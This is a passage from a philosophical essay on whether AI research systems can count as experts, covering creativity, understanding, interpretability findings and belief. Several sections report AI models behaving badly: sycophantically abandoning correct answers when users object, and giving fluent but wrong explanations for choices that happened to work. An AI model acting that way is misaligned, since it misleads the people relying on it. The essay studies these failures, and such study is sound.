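Brute-force search is harder to dismiss, because AI systems do search, sometimes with dozens of agents at once. The program that lists every Lean proof would eventually answer any question, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, so in practice it would never reach a 70-page argument. If "capacity" means what something can do with the time and computers it has, this program has almost none. An AI system that finds a proof in a few hours must have some way of deciding which steps are worth trying, so it is not using brute force, whether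 or not we call that ability insight.

A telescope passes both of these tests. Telescopes have helped astronomers settle disputed questions for centuries, reliably and without luck or blind search. Nobody thinks a telescope is an expert, presumably because it supplies observations that astronomers have to turn into answers. An AI research system takes a question and returns an answer with an argument for it. Automated surveys make this contrast less clear, since software attached to a telescope can report that a star has exploded, which is a true answer to a new question. But that software answers one kind of question by one procedure. A mathematical AI system can take up an unfamiliar problem and choose a method for it, so it is better described as having a "capacity to advance the field".

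The system may still be an instrument. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The telescope example shows only that being useful to experts, however often, does not make something an expert.

### Advancing a field without its own expertise

A system might also be able to solve a field's problems without using anything that people in the field know. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2026) introduces the term "disciplinary creativity" for creatively applying a discipline's expertise to a problem that its experts value. One of his examples is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He contrasts the proof with a case in which imaginary physicists design a working vaccine using only statistical mechanics, with no immunology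 or virology. Their work is creative, but it doesn't count as disciplinary creativity in immunology.

Duede then compares two uses of computers in mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They showed that every counterexample must contain a configuration from a finite list, and a computer checked that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. Much of the work was mechanical checking, but Appel and Haken devised the mathematical plan. Duede thinks the computer only extended their abilities.

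The other case is a 2023 result about cap sets. Here, a cap set is a collection of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. There are 3^8 = 6,561 points and 2^6561 possible collections, too many to try them all. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the outline of a program for building cap sets and had it write the part that ranks the points. Separate software ran each program, rejected any collection that broke the rule and scored the rest by size. The best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system had found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

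According to Duede, only the scoring software contained any combinatorics, the branch of mathematics the problem comes from. The model had extra training on computer code but none aimed at mathematics, and the same setup works on quite different problems. He concludes that the approach was probably creative, but that it displaced mathematical creativity, whereas Appel and Haken's computer had extended it.

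If Duede is right, the cap-set system is close to a counterexample to Croce. It produced a true answer that combinatorialists valued, it could do the same elsewhere, and it used almost none of their expertise. But Duede may understate how much mathematics the researchers contributed. The outline they supplied included the idea of building the set by ranking points, which is a mathematical idea. One of them, Jordan Ellenberg, had already helped prove an important limit on the size of cap sets.

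The 2026 systems, by contrast, use the field's own theorems and techniques, and Yuen recognised his paper as the starting point of one proof. By Duede's definition, this looks much more like disciplinary creativity than the cap-set result does, provided that a machine can have expertise to apply, which is the point in dispute. Duede's example is better evidence that something can advance a field without the field's expertise than that today's systems do so.

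### Do the research abilities need motives?

Croce counts the research abilities as intellectual virtues, and many philosophers think that a virtue needs the right motive. On their view, a researcher who defends an unpopular result is intellectually courageous only if she does it out of a love of truth rather than for publicity. It would be very hard to show that an AI system has such a motive.

In his paper on groups, Croce sets a weaker requirement. He follows the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguishes virtues that need a good motive, such as kindness, from virtues that work more like skills, such as vigilance. A soldier can be vigilant because of her training, without having reflected on why vigilance is good, as long as she is committed to watching for the enemy and reliably does it. Croce allows that research abilities can also be of this second kind. A team of biologists can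 show intellectual courage by dividing up the work of defending their research in public, even if none of them has the motive that courage normally needs.

The skill version still requires a commitment to the goal, and people will disagree about whether a model's steady pursuit of a goal is a commitment. This may not matter for the capacity condition, though. Croce requires the abilities on the grounds that a talented person without them would fail to contribute. If a system keeps contributing, we can't conclude that it lacks the capacity just because it has no motive.

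AI systems show the research abilities unevenly if those abilities are understood as dispositions. Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on Price's problem began with the same standard moves, and that there seemed to have been "some kind of mental block". The model instead began with a formula well known in neighbouring areas, which is at least consistent with open-mindedness. Perseverance is less certain, since OpenAI wrote at least one long prompt mainly to make its model try hard. Curiosity and autonomy are the weakest, because people have chosen nearly all of the problems. This gap matters because Croce describes the research abilities as ways to *find* new problems as well as to face them. But it probably does not rule out expertise, since a mathematician who spent a career solving other people's problems would still be an expert.

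Some philosophers think expertise depends partly on motives. *Psychology's Reform Movement Needs a Reconceptualization of Scientific Expertise* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2023) defines an expert as a reliable informant in a scientific domain. On this view, reliability requires responsibility as well as competence, including a desire to advance knowledge and pass it on honestly. The paper's example is Diederik Stapel, a distinguished social psychologist who made up the data for dozens of papers. Stapel had knowledge and skill, and on Croce's definition he arguably kept the capacity to advance psychology throughout. Uygun Tunç and Tunç say he was not an expert, because he used his skill to misinform people.

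Motives matter when others have to take a researcher's word for something. Stapel's readers could not see that he hadn't run the experiments. In mathematics, a dishonest author's proof is as good as anyone else's once Lean has checked it. A missing motive is therefore a much weaker objection to calling a system an expert on the permanent than to calling it an expert in a field where its reports are the only evidence others have.

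### Which thing would be the expert?

"The AI" can refer to a model, an agent, a team of many agents working together, or that team along with the people who use it. A model is a trained network, which does nothing until someone runs it. An agent is one run of the model on one task, and it may last only a few hours.

The single agent does the proving, but it is an odd candidate for an expert. It has typically produced one result by the time it stops, so if a capacity shows itself over many occasions, most of the evidence comes from other runs. Those runs have the model in common, and people credit the track record to the model by name. Being idle between runs does not disqualify the model, since human experts keep their expertise while they sleep. But the model's abilities depend on its software, instructions and computing time, so it is more accurate to credit a model *in a given set-up*.

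Sometimes an AI system's performance depends mostly on the set-up around the model. The cap-set system needed its scoring software, without which the language model could not have told good programs from bad ones. Uygun Tunç and Tunç hold that when only a whole team can deliver the performance, the team is the expert, and its joint competence can include its technological tools. Croce's account of groups supports a similar view. In his example, engineers each test one aspect of a new material for drones, and a computer combines their results into a prediction. He says the team can then know that the material is strong enough, although no single engineer does.

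*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) builds on this account and concludes that an AI system can't be an expert by itself, because it lacks the necessary understanding and intellectual abilities. It also concludes that a person who has properly taken up an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert. This would resolve the triad, because the hybrid has the capacity and its human part understands.

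Treating the person and the AI system together as the expert works well for some results. Price's proof was in poor shape at first, and it took Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate, to see that it was special, and then Lichtman and Tao to work out its argument and shorten it. The protein binders also need people and laboratories. The approach works badly when a person only asks the system to prove a famous conjecture, because almost anyone could do that, so there is little reason to count that person as part of the expert.

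Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is the hardest case for the hybrid view. The researchers who helped with the presentation presumably understood mathematics far better than most people, so a hybrid that included them would satisfy Croce's understanding condition. But their understanding played no part in producing or checking the proof, and the hybrid would have met the condition even if they had been absent while Claude worked.

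## Does an expert have to understand, and do AI systems understand?

The hybrid view attributes understanding to the people who work with an AI system because it assumes that the system has none. Whether that assumption is right depends partly on what "understanding" means, and philosophers use the word in several ways.

*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is, roughly, grasping a correct explanation of why something happens. Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, as when a mechanic can tell how changing one part of a car will affect the rest. Pragmatic understanding is closer to know-how, such as a pianist's command of the piano or a biologist's skill with fruit flies. Croce's understanding condition mostly concerns objectual understanding, because it is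 about how the parts of a subject fit together.

### How to test a machine for understanding

One can turn each of Elgin's dimensions of understanding (breadth, depth and significance) into a test. For breadth, one could ask a system how a new theorem bears on other parts of mathematics. For depth, one could ask for consequences that nobody has written down. A good example is to ask which step of the proof of VP ≠ VNP fails in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Every number there equals its own negative, so the determinant's minus signs make no difference and the permanent is as easy to compute as the determinant. Any correct proof that the permanent is hard must therefore break down in that arithmetic. Someone who understands the proof in depth should be able to say where, which someone who had only learned it by heart, like Denny, could not do.

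Significance is harder to test, because there is no answer key. One could ask a system which of a hundred true statements are worth proving and compare its choices with mathematicians'. But mathematicians disagree about this, and a system could do well by copying the opinions in its training data.

The philosopher Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. As Stuart reports his account, a scientist understands a phenomenon by having an explanation that fits the evidence, doesn't contradict itself and rests on a theory the scientist finds intelligible. A theory is intelligible to particular scientists if its features make it easy for them to use, for instance to build models of new cases. One could test whether a theory is intelligible to a machine by giving the machine the theory and an unfamiliar phenomenon and seeing whether it can build a model. Because intelligibility depends on the user,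 a theory that no human can work with might still be intelligible to a machine with different skills.

De Regt, with Barman, Caron and Claasen, has also designed a test of understanding for both people and machines. It measures how far an agent has a sufficiently complete representation of a phenomenon, can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can correctly say what would have happened if things had been different, such as how much weaker the Moon's tides would be if it were twice as far away. The test is functional because it measures what the agent can do, regardless of whether the agent is conscious.

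Stuart doubts that behaviour can show whether a machine has a representation of anything. He also thinks most advanced language models might pass the other two parts, and he takes this as a reason to distrust the test. Someone who thinks the models do understand would draw the opposite conclusion.

### The case against

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that no degree of accuracy can make an AI system an expert, because AI systems lack both the understanding and the intellectual abilities that an expert needs. They are replying to scholars who think that people may be obliged to rely on a sufficiently accurate AI system as they would on an expert. According to a university summary, IBME's *New Publication*, the argument covers large language models, and AI systems can have at most a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts.

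The premise about what an expert needs is a claim about the concept of expertise, so progress in AI can't make it out of date. The premise about intellectual abilities is the most vulnerable to progress, because it describes what AI systems did in 2024. A typical accurate system then took in, for example, a medical scan and returned a diagnosis, and it would be odd to call that perseverance or self-scrutiny. An agent that works on a conjecture for hours, abandons approaches that fail and checks its proof in Lean at least appears to show both.

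Whether the premise about understanding will still hold for better AI systems depends on what understanding requires. Improvements will make no difference if it requires something that no such machine could have. But if it requires doing something that the systems of 2024 could not do, someone has to check again with each new generation.

Better performance alone would not overturn Stuart's argument, which begins with the difference between an ability and a skill. Being able to see what is in front of you is an ability, and having it is not an achievement. A radiologist's proficiency at spotting tumours is a skill, because she acquired it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she uses it. According to Stuart, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if it has the skills to manipulate that system reliably towards its goals *and* deserves praise for having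 gained them.

To deserve praise, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them. Stuart argues that algorithms meet neither condition. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is. It also has no purposes or reasons, so it does not really act. It therefore has no pragmatic understanding. Grasping a scientific explanation or a body of theory often takes skill with concepts, so Stuart concludes that current and near-future algorithms can't have these other two kinds of understanding either, at least when such skill is needed.

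Stuart assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, which he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI, and doesn't try to prove it. AlphaFold is also a convenient example for him because it answers only one kind of question. A language model can at least generate an explanation of what a protein is and how one might test a claim about it, though people disagree about whether that amounts to awareness.

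The requirement of praise seems too strong. Suppose a woman wakes from a coma with a complete command of algebraic geometry, having never studied it. She deserves no praise for acquiring it, but if she can teach the subject, extend it and find mistakes in other people's proofs, it would be strange to deny that she understands it. Stuart allows for understanding without praise only where the task is very easy, such as reading a stop sign, or where the skill no longer counts as special.

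He worries that without requiring responsibility, we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with achievements. But we could also exclude them because they can't explain anything or say what would have happened if things had been different.

### Evidence from inside the models

A functional test can mislead if the answers were in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining how a model arrives at its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this kind of research to argue that models have three levels of understanding. A model connects different descriptions of one object at the first level, different facts about the world at the second, and many facts under one principle at the third.

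At the lowest level of understanding, a model has an internal pattern of activity that represents the same thing across different descriptions of it. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model does and isn't merely correlated with the bridge.

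The evidence for the next level comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They also left out every game that began with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, yet the model learned to produce legal moves even in those games. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probes' error rates were as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, the model switched to moves that were legal only on the altered board.

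Principled understanding is the highest level, and the best example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the researchers held some back as a test. At first the network, much like Denny, got every sum in its training set right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

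The researchers found that the network had replaced its stored answers with a method. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. It combines the angles for a and b using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. When k is 1, the peak is so flat that if the correct answer is 13, 12 and 14 score almost as high. A larger k gives a sharper peak, but also gives high scores to wrong answers elsewhere on the circle. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores high for all five.

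This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such systems can only memorise. It is less clear that it shows understanding, since a pocket calculator also follows a correct general method for addition and understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that an engineer put the method into the calculator, whereas the network found its own. That is a real difference, but only in where the method came from. The network still can't do anything with modular addition except add, so by Elgin's standards its understanding has almost no breadth.

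Large models have a broader range but are messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, from rote memory to general principles. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that puts the total at about 92 with others that work out its last digits. Researchers also found a mechanism that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible often override it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models do have some understanding, but that people should not trust them as they would trust a person who had it, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

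A model can also represent something correctly and fail to use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on physician-written medical cases, some of which described a hazard. Given one hazardous case and one harmless case, a probe of the model's internal activity would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. But in its written answers, the model caught only 45.1% of the hazards. If understanding is partly skill in using what one knows, the probe's score is weak evidence of how much this model understood.

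### Correct definitions and failed applications

The best-known evidence against understanding in language models is about the same gap between knowing and using. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining why exams work on people. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

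More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example or definition valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if every *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. This need not hold for a machine's interpretations. A machine that answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept has what the paper calls potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

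The researchers tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define. They asked the models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 27% of the time, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because the scale sets random guessing at 1.

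In a second experiment, the researchers asked models for an example or non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself often enough to score 0.64 on the same kind of scale, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 0.03. The researchers also had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers, which gave an average failure score of 0.62. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the scaling and halves the scores. The average failure rate is then about 31% of gradings, which is still high.

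The comparison with people is weaker than the rest of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes. Some are hard to imagine in a person, as when GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't. But in some tasks the models judged whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with the experts about which posts show it.

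All seven models are now old. Tests published in 2026 find similar gaps in newer ones, though the gaps vary a great deal:

| Test | What the models knew | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about what people know | Llama identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time | It answered 27.5% of questions applying this correctly |
| Lists of acceptable answers | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging single answers | On the simplest task, they scored 0.26 and 0.08 lower at listing them |
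| Experiments in Minecraft | Researchers helped GPT-5.2 to identify and discover what it needed | It still failed 40% of the time |
| Cancer treatment decisions | Models had the relevant clinical knowledge | They failed to turn it into a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases |

The first row comes from *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which also found that better prompting closes part of the gap. This suggests that the model sometimes has what it needs but fails to use it. The second row comes from *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which tested models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results probably understate what the models can do. But both models still had a large gap when the task involved computer code.

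The Minecraft figures, from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), matter more for research because the agents had to discover by experiment how something worked and then use what they found. Without help, GPT-5.2 succeeded 25.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 21.0%. With help, they reached 60% and 59%, and the paper attributes the remaining failures to applying the knowledge. In the cancer study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), the gap was largest in the most cautious models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one, so a small gap in that study does not indicate better understanding.

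Failing to apply knowledge doesn't always mean failing to understand it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they try to follow it. The mistakes disappear if the models have a separate program run the algorithm. Most people who understand long division would also make mistakes dividing one 30-digit number by another, and would do better with a computer.

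An AI system can also succeed while explaining its success wrongly, or explain a problem correctly and still fail to solve it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune two kinds of software. In one task they chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, and could see little of what the hardware was doing. Their choices often worked while their explanations were wrong, with a gap of 31 percentage points. In the other task they chose settings for training a model and could see much more. Their explanations were often right but their choices didn't help, with a gap of 30 points the other way. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The two gaps combine to a swing of 61 points, with a confidence interval of 33 to 91, so the size is uncertain but the direction is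 fairly clear.

None of these tests covers the systems behind the autumn's proofs, and a long proof in Lean is a hard test of whether a system can apply concepts. A system that could define the determinant but not use it correctly would not get through 73,000 lines that use such definitions repeatedly. Lean lets a system discard every attempt that fails, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there were, but the system still has to produce the attempts that work.

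Croce's condition also requires only more understanding than most people have. By functional standards, the best systems very probably meet it in the parts of mathematics where they have proved new theorems. They might not meet it in other fields, or might fail to recognise a slant rhyme. Meeting it in mathematics would resolve the inconsistent triad there without changing Croce's definition. Someone who agrees with Stuart that understanding requires responsibility will not accept this resolution, and further performance tests would not settle the disagreement.

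### Can people supply the understanding?

Even if Stuart is right that the systems understand nothing, people may still come to understand what the systems produce. On this view, the model discovered the unit distance proof before anyone understood it, and outside mathematicians came to understand it when they rewrote it.

Stuart offers two accounts of how a group that includes an AI system can understand something. In the first, responsibility and skill are spread across a laboratory's members and instruments, so any laboratory using AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. In the second, the laboratory is itself an agent that can understand things none of its members do, an idea Stuart admits is metaphysically controversial. The first account requires at least some people with the relevant skills, and a group whose members can only check that Lean accepts a proof has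 very few of those skills. They may understand how to use the system, but that is much less than understanding the zeta function.

Mathematicians can use a theorem whose proof nobody understands, but they can't tell which of the proof's ideas would work on a related problem, or teach those ideas to a student. The loss may be greater in laboratory science. A test can show that a protein binds to its target, but someone who doesn't know why it binds has little to guide them when the next design fails.

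Another AI system might be able to adapt the argument instead. If intelligibility depends on the user, as de Regt thinks, a field could keep producing answers for a long time from work only machines can use. Whether that would be progress depends on what science is for. Some philosophers think its main aim is understanding, presumably understanding that somebody has.

People may also think they understand an AI result when they don't. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". In one experiment they cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for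 their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

These experiments did not involve professional scientists working with AI, so applying the warning to them is an extrapolation. The warning also doesn't seem to fit mathematicians' reaction to the Riemann proof, since hardly anyone claims to understand the proof. The danger is probably greater when a system gives a short, fluent explanation along with its result. Chacón Sartori's models gave coherent but often wrong reasons for choices that worked. A reader who saw only the success and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Readers can partly protect themselves by trying to reconstruct the argument without looking at the explanation, or by predicting what will happen in a case it doesn't mention.

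Messeri and Crockett describe another illusion that this would not correct. Researchers may believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools. In mathematics, those are problems that have been stated exactly and can be checked automatically. Better models might not help, because the more such problems they solve, the easier it is to overlook questions that nobody has yet stated precisely.

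## Does an expert need stable beliefs?

People who understand a subject have beliefs about it, and most definitions of expertise assume this. Goldman counts an expert's true beliefs. Croce measures the depth of someone's understanding partly by the number of propositions in their network of beliefs. Something without beliefs would score zero on both measures, even if it proved many theorems. Croce's capacity condition is more lenient because it requires an expert to give true answers but not to believe them.

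Deference also seems to require a source that has beliefs, since to defer to a source is to adopt a view because the source holds it. A tossed coin can give the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but it has no view, so nobody can defer to it.

The complaint that AI systems don't really believe anything may mean one of three things. The systems may have no beliefs at all. They may have something like beliefs that change when a user rewords the question or objects to the answer. Or they may not recognize the limits of their knowledge, and answer just as confidently when they are guessing. These faults can occur separately. For example, an encyclopedia gives the same answer every time without believing anything, and a crank can have unshakable beliefs without recognizing the limits of his knowledge.

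### Contributing without believing

Human researchers sometimes publish conclusions they don't believe, and Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that there is nothing wrong with this. Many philosophers think that a speaker should assert something only if it is true, or only if she has good reason to think so, or only if she believes it. Dang and Bright think that a conclusion a scientist presents to other scientists in a paper, talk or poster can properly break all of these rules at once.

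Dang and Bright imagine a scientist, Zahra, who spends months testing a new hypothesis by the best methods in her field. She knows that the existing research as a whole doesn't support it, and she doesn't think she has proved it. She argues for it in a leading journal anyway. The referees are sceptical too, but they accept the paper because the work is sound. Later studies show that the hypothesis is false. Dang and Bright think Zahra did just what a scientist should do.

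Their real example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he defended the theory that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs, each a positive and a negative particle bound together. Charles Barkla's experiments already counted against it, and in a private letter of 1910 Bragg claimed only that it was the best model anyone could devise at the time. In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which settled the dispute against him. But the dispute was useful because Bragg had worked with high-energy X-rays and Barkla with low-energy ones, and their conflicting results helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced. Both men won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays.

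The argument against requiring belief is that a scientist who knows the history of her field knows that new results on hard questions are often wrong, so if she reasons well, she will doubt her own. If researchers had to believe what they publish, only people who didn't know this record or thought they were exceptions to it could publish, and Dang and Bright don't think a good system can depend on ignorance or arrogance. Zahra could write only that her data *suggest* the hypothesis, since she does believe they suggest it. But other scientists would still have to decide whether the hypothesis was worth testing, and her private opinion would make little difference to their decision.

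Bragg's theory was false, so it isn't the kind of contribution Croce has in mind. But if later studies had confirmed Zahra's hypothesis, she would have given a true answer to a disputed question while doubting it, and the capacity condition would not exclude her.

If researchers don't believe their theories, something else has to explain why they defend them for years. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher calls it endorsement, an attitude of committed advocacy that a researcher can rationally take towards a favoured theory during inquiry. It differs from belief and, as Fleisher adds in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, from degree of belief. A physicist might endorse a theory she considers only 20% likely because physics will do better if somebody works on it. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that endorsement can be more resilient than belief, and answers the worry that it is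 insincere by replying that it doesn't deceive anyone. That reply seems right among specialists who know the custom, but it is less convincing for an outsider who takes the paper at face value.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a primary-school teacher who is a creationist for religious reasons. Stella recognises that the evidence strongly favours evolution, and she thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but her pupils can come to know it from her. Lackey concludes that speakers don't have to believe what they assert, but it must be reasonable to believe, and they must assert it for that reason.

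A critic can answer that all three people have many beliefs. Zahra presumably believes her measurements, Bragg believed his theory was the best available, and Stella believes the evidence favours evolution. Stella is also passing on the work of biologists who do believe it, so her pupils may be deferring to them. The examples show that someone can contribute or teach without believing a particular conclusion. They don't show that someone can do so without any beliefs, and no human example could. But Lean would accept the proof of VP ≠ VNP whether or not Claude believed it, so in mathematics, at least, the contribution doesn't seem to depend on belief.

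The human examples also have the stability that people find lacking in AI systems. Bragg defended his theory for five years, and anyone could have learned what it was by asking him at any point in that time. Stella will presumably teach the same lesson next year.

Dang and Bright also limit their argument to what scientists tell one another. They apply a different standard to statements made to policymakers, such as the reports of the UN's climate panel. Human scientists usually know which audience they are addressing, although newspapers often report on journal articles. An AI research system may give the same paragraph to a specialist and to an official. A conclusion that nobody believes is safe to give to the specialist, who will test it, but not to the official, who will act on it.

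### Ascribing beliefs to a model

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. It is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a special kind of belief, so models have beliefs. But beliefs are supposed to be true, and a model's internal states may not have to meet that standard. A model first learns by predicting text, and a popular misconception may be a correct prediction of what people will write.

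Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that what a system is trained to do doesn't settle how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people track the truth about some things. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. To find out whether a model does this, they would look inside it for something that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes. Methods that work on people are less useful here. For example, economists can discover what someone believes by offering bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not want them.

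They propose four standards, which a model's internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
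- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation should work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation when it produces its output.

Othello-GPT's internal record of the board does well on the criterion of use, since the model changed its moves when researchers altered the record. The medical model described earlier does worse, because its written answers missed many hazards that were represented in its internal activity. If it believed that the patients were in danger, that belief often didn't affect what it told them.

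A probe's accuracy alone can mislead us about what a model believes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the test sentences contained "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had not been detecting truth, but this counts against them more than against the model, which may have had beliefs that they missed. Coherence is not enough either, because a model could have a fairly coherent record of what most Westerners believe that is distinct from its own beliefs.

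These standards are hardest to apply to disputed questions. Researchers need settled facts to test for accuracy, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about whether string theory is correct or whether AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade. But the capacity condition is about disputed questions. If a representation is accurate on settled facts and works the same way across many subjects, it is reasonable to use it to infer a model's view on a disputed question. This is still an extrapolation, and nobody can check it against known answers.

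### Rewording, role-play and pressure

A belief about two things, such as a cup and a dog, shouldn't depend on which one the question mentions first. In tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o often contradicted itself about its own examples, but the reasoning model o3-mini hardly ever did. Language models therefore don't inevitably contradict themselves. Longer reasoning may remove much of the problem, though the two models also differ in other ways.

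A model can change its answer without changing its view. A model playing a medieval physician will recommend bleeding the patient, which is no more inconsistent than an actor's performance. Cases are harder to judge when nobody has clearly asked for a performance. If a user asks what "a leading optimist" would say about a theory and then asks a follow-up question, it may be unclear whether the reply is still in character. The internal approach offers a way to tell. The model is playing a part if its words change but its record of what is true stays the same, while a change in that record is closer to a change of belief.

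After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. A model trained this way may abandon a correct answer because the user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

A good expert should sometimes become less confident when people object, so a test has to separate reasonable changes from sycophantic ones. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer and the user says only "I don't think that's right". If users object to 20% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. The odds that it is correct fall from 9:1 to 3:1, because 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The model should lower its confidence to 75% but still give the same answer. If users object equally often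 to right and wrong answers, its confidence shouldn't change at all. In both cases, a model that changes its answer has overreacted, unless the user also gave it an argument.

### Two sessions, two answers

Suppose a biologist has designed a protein that ought to bind to a target and doesn't. She asks an AI research system why. On Monday it answers that the protein probably folds into the wrong shape, and it gives a page of reasons. On Tuesday she starts a new session and asks again in slightly different words, without adding any new evidence. The system gives an equally good page of reasons to think the protein folds correctly but can't reach the binding site.

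A human colleague who gave one answer on Monday and a different one on Tuesday could at least explain the change, because she would remember what she said on Monday. A language model starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, unless it has a memory feature. Without one, Tuesday's session contains no sign that the answer has changed.

When the system's two answers differ, it is unclear what the biologist could defer to. Tuesday's answer isn't more reliable just because it came later. If she picks the answer with the stronger argument, she is relying on her own judgement, which may be sensible but isn't deference. She could defer on the points where the two answers agree. If both say that a contaminated sample is unlikely, the system has given the same view under two different wordings, though two sessions are limited evidence that the view is stable.

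She could also ask the question in 21 separate sessions. If 14 of them give the folding as the cause, she has something more stable to defer to, because another 21 sessions would probably split in a similar way. But the share of sessions that give an answer isn't the probability that it's right. To estimate that probability, she would need to know how often the majority answer had been correct on similar questions with the same split.

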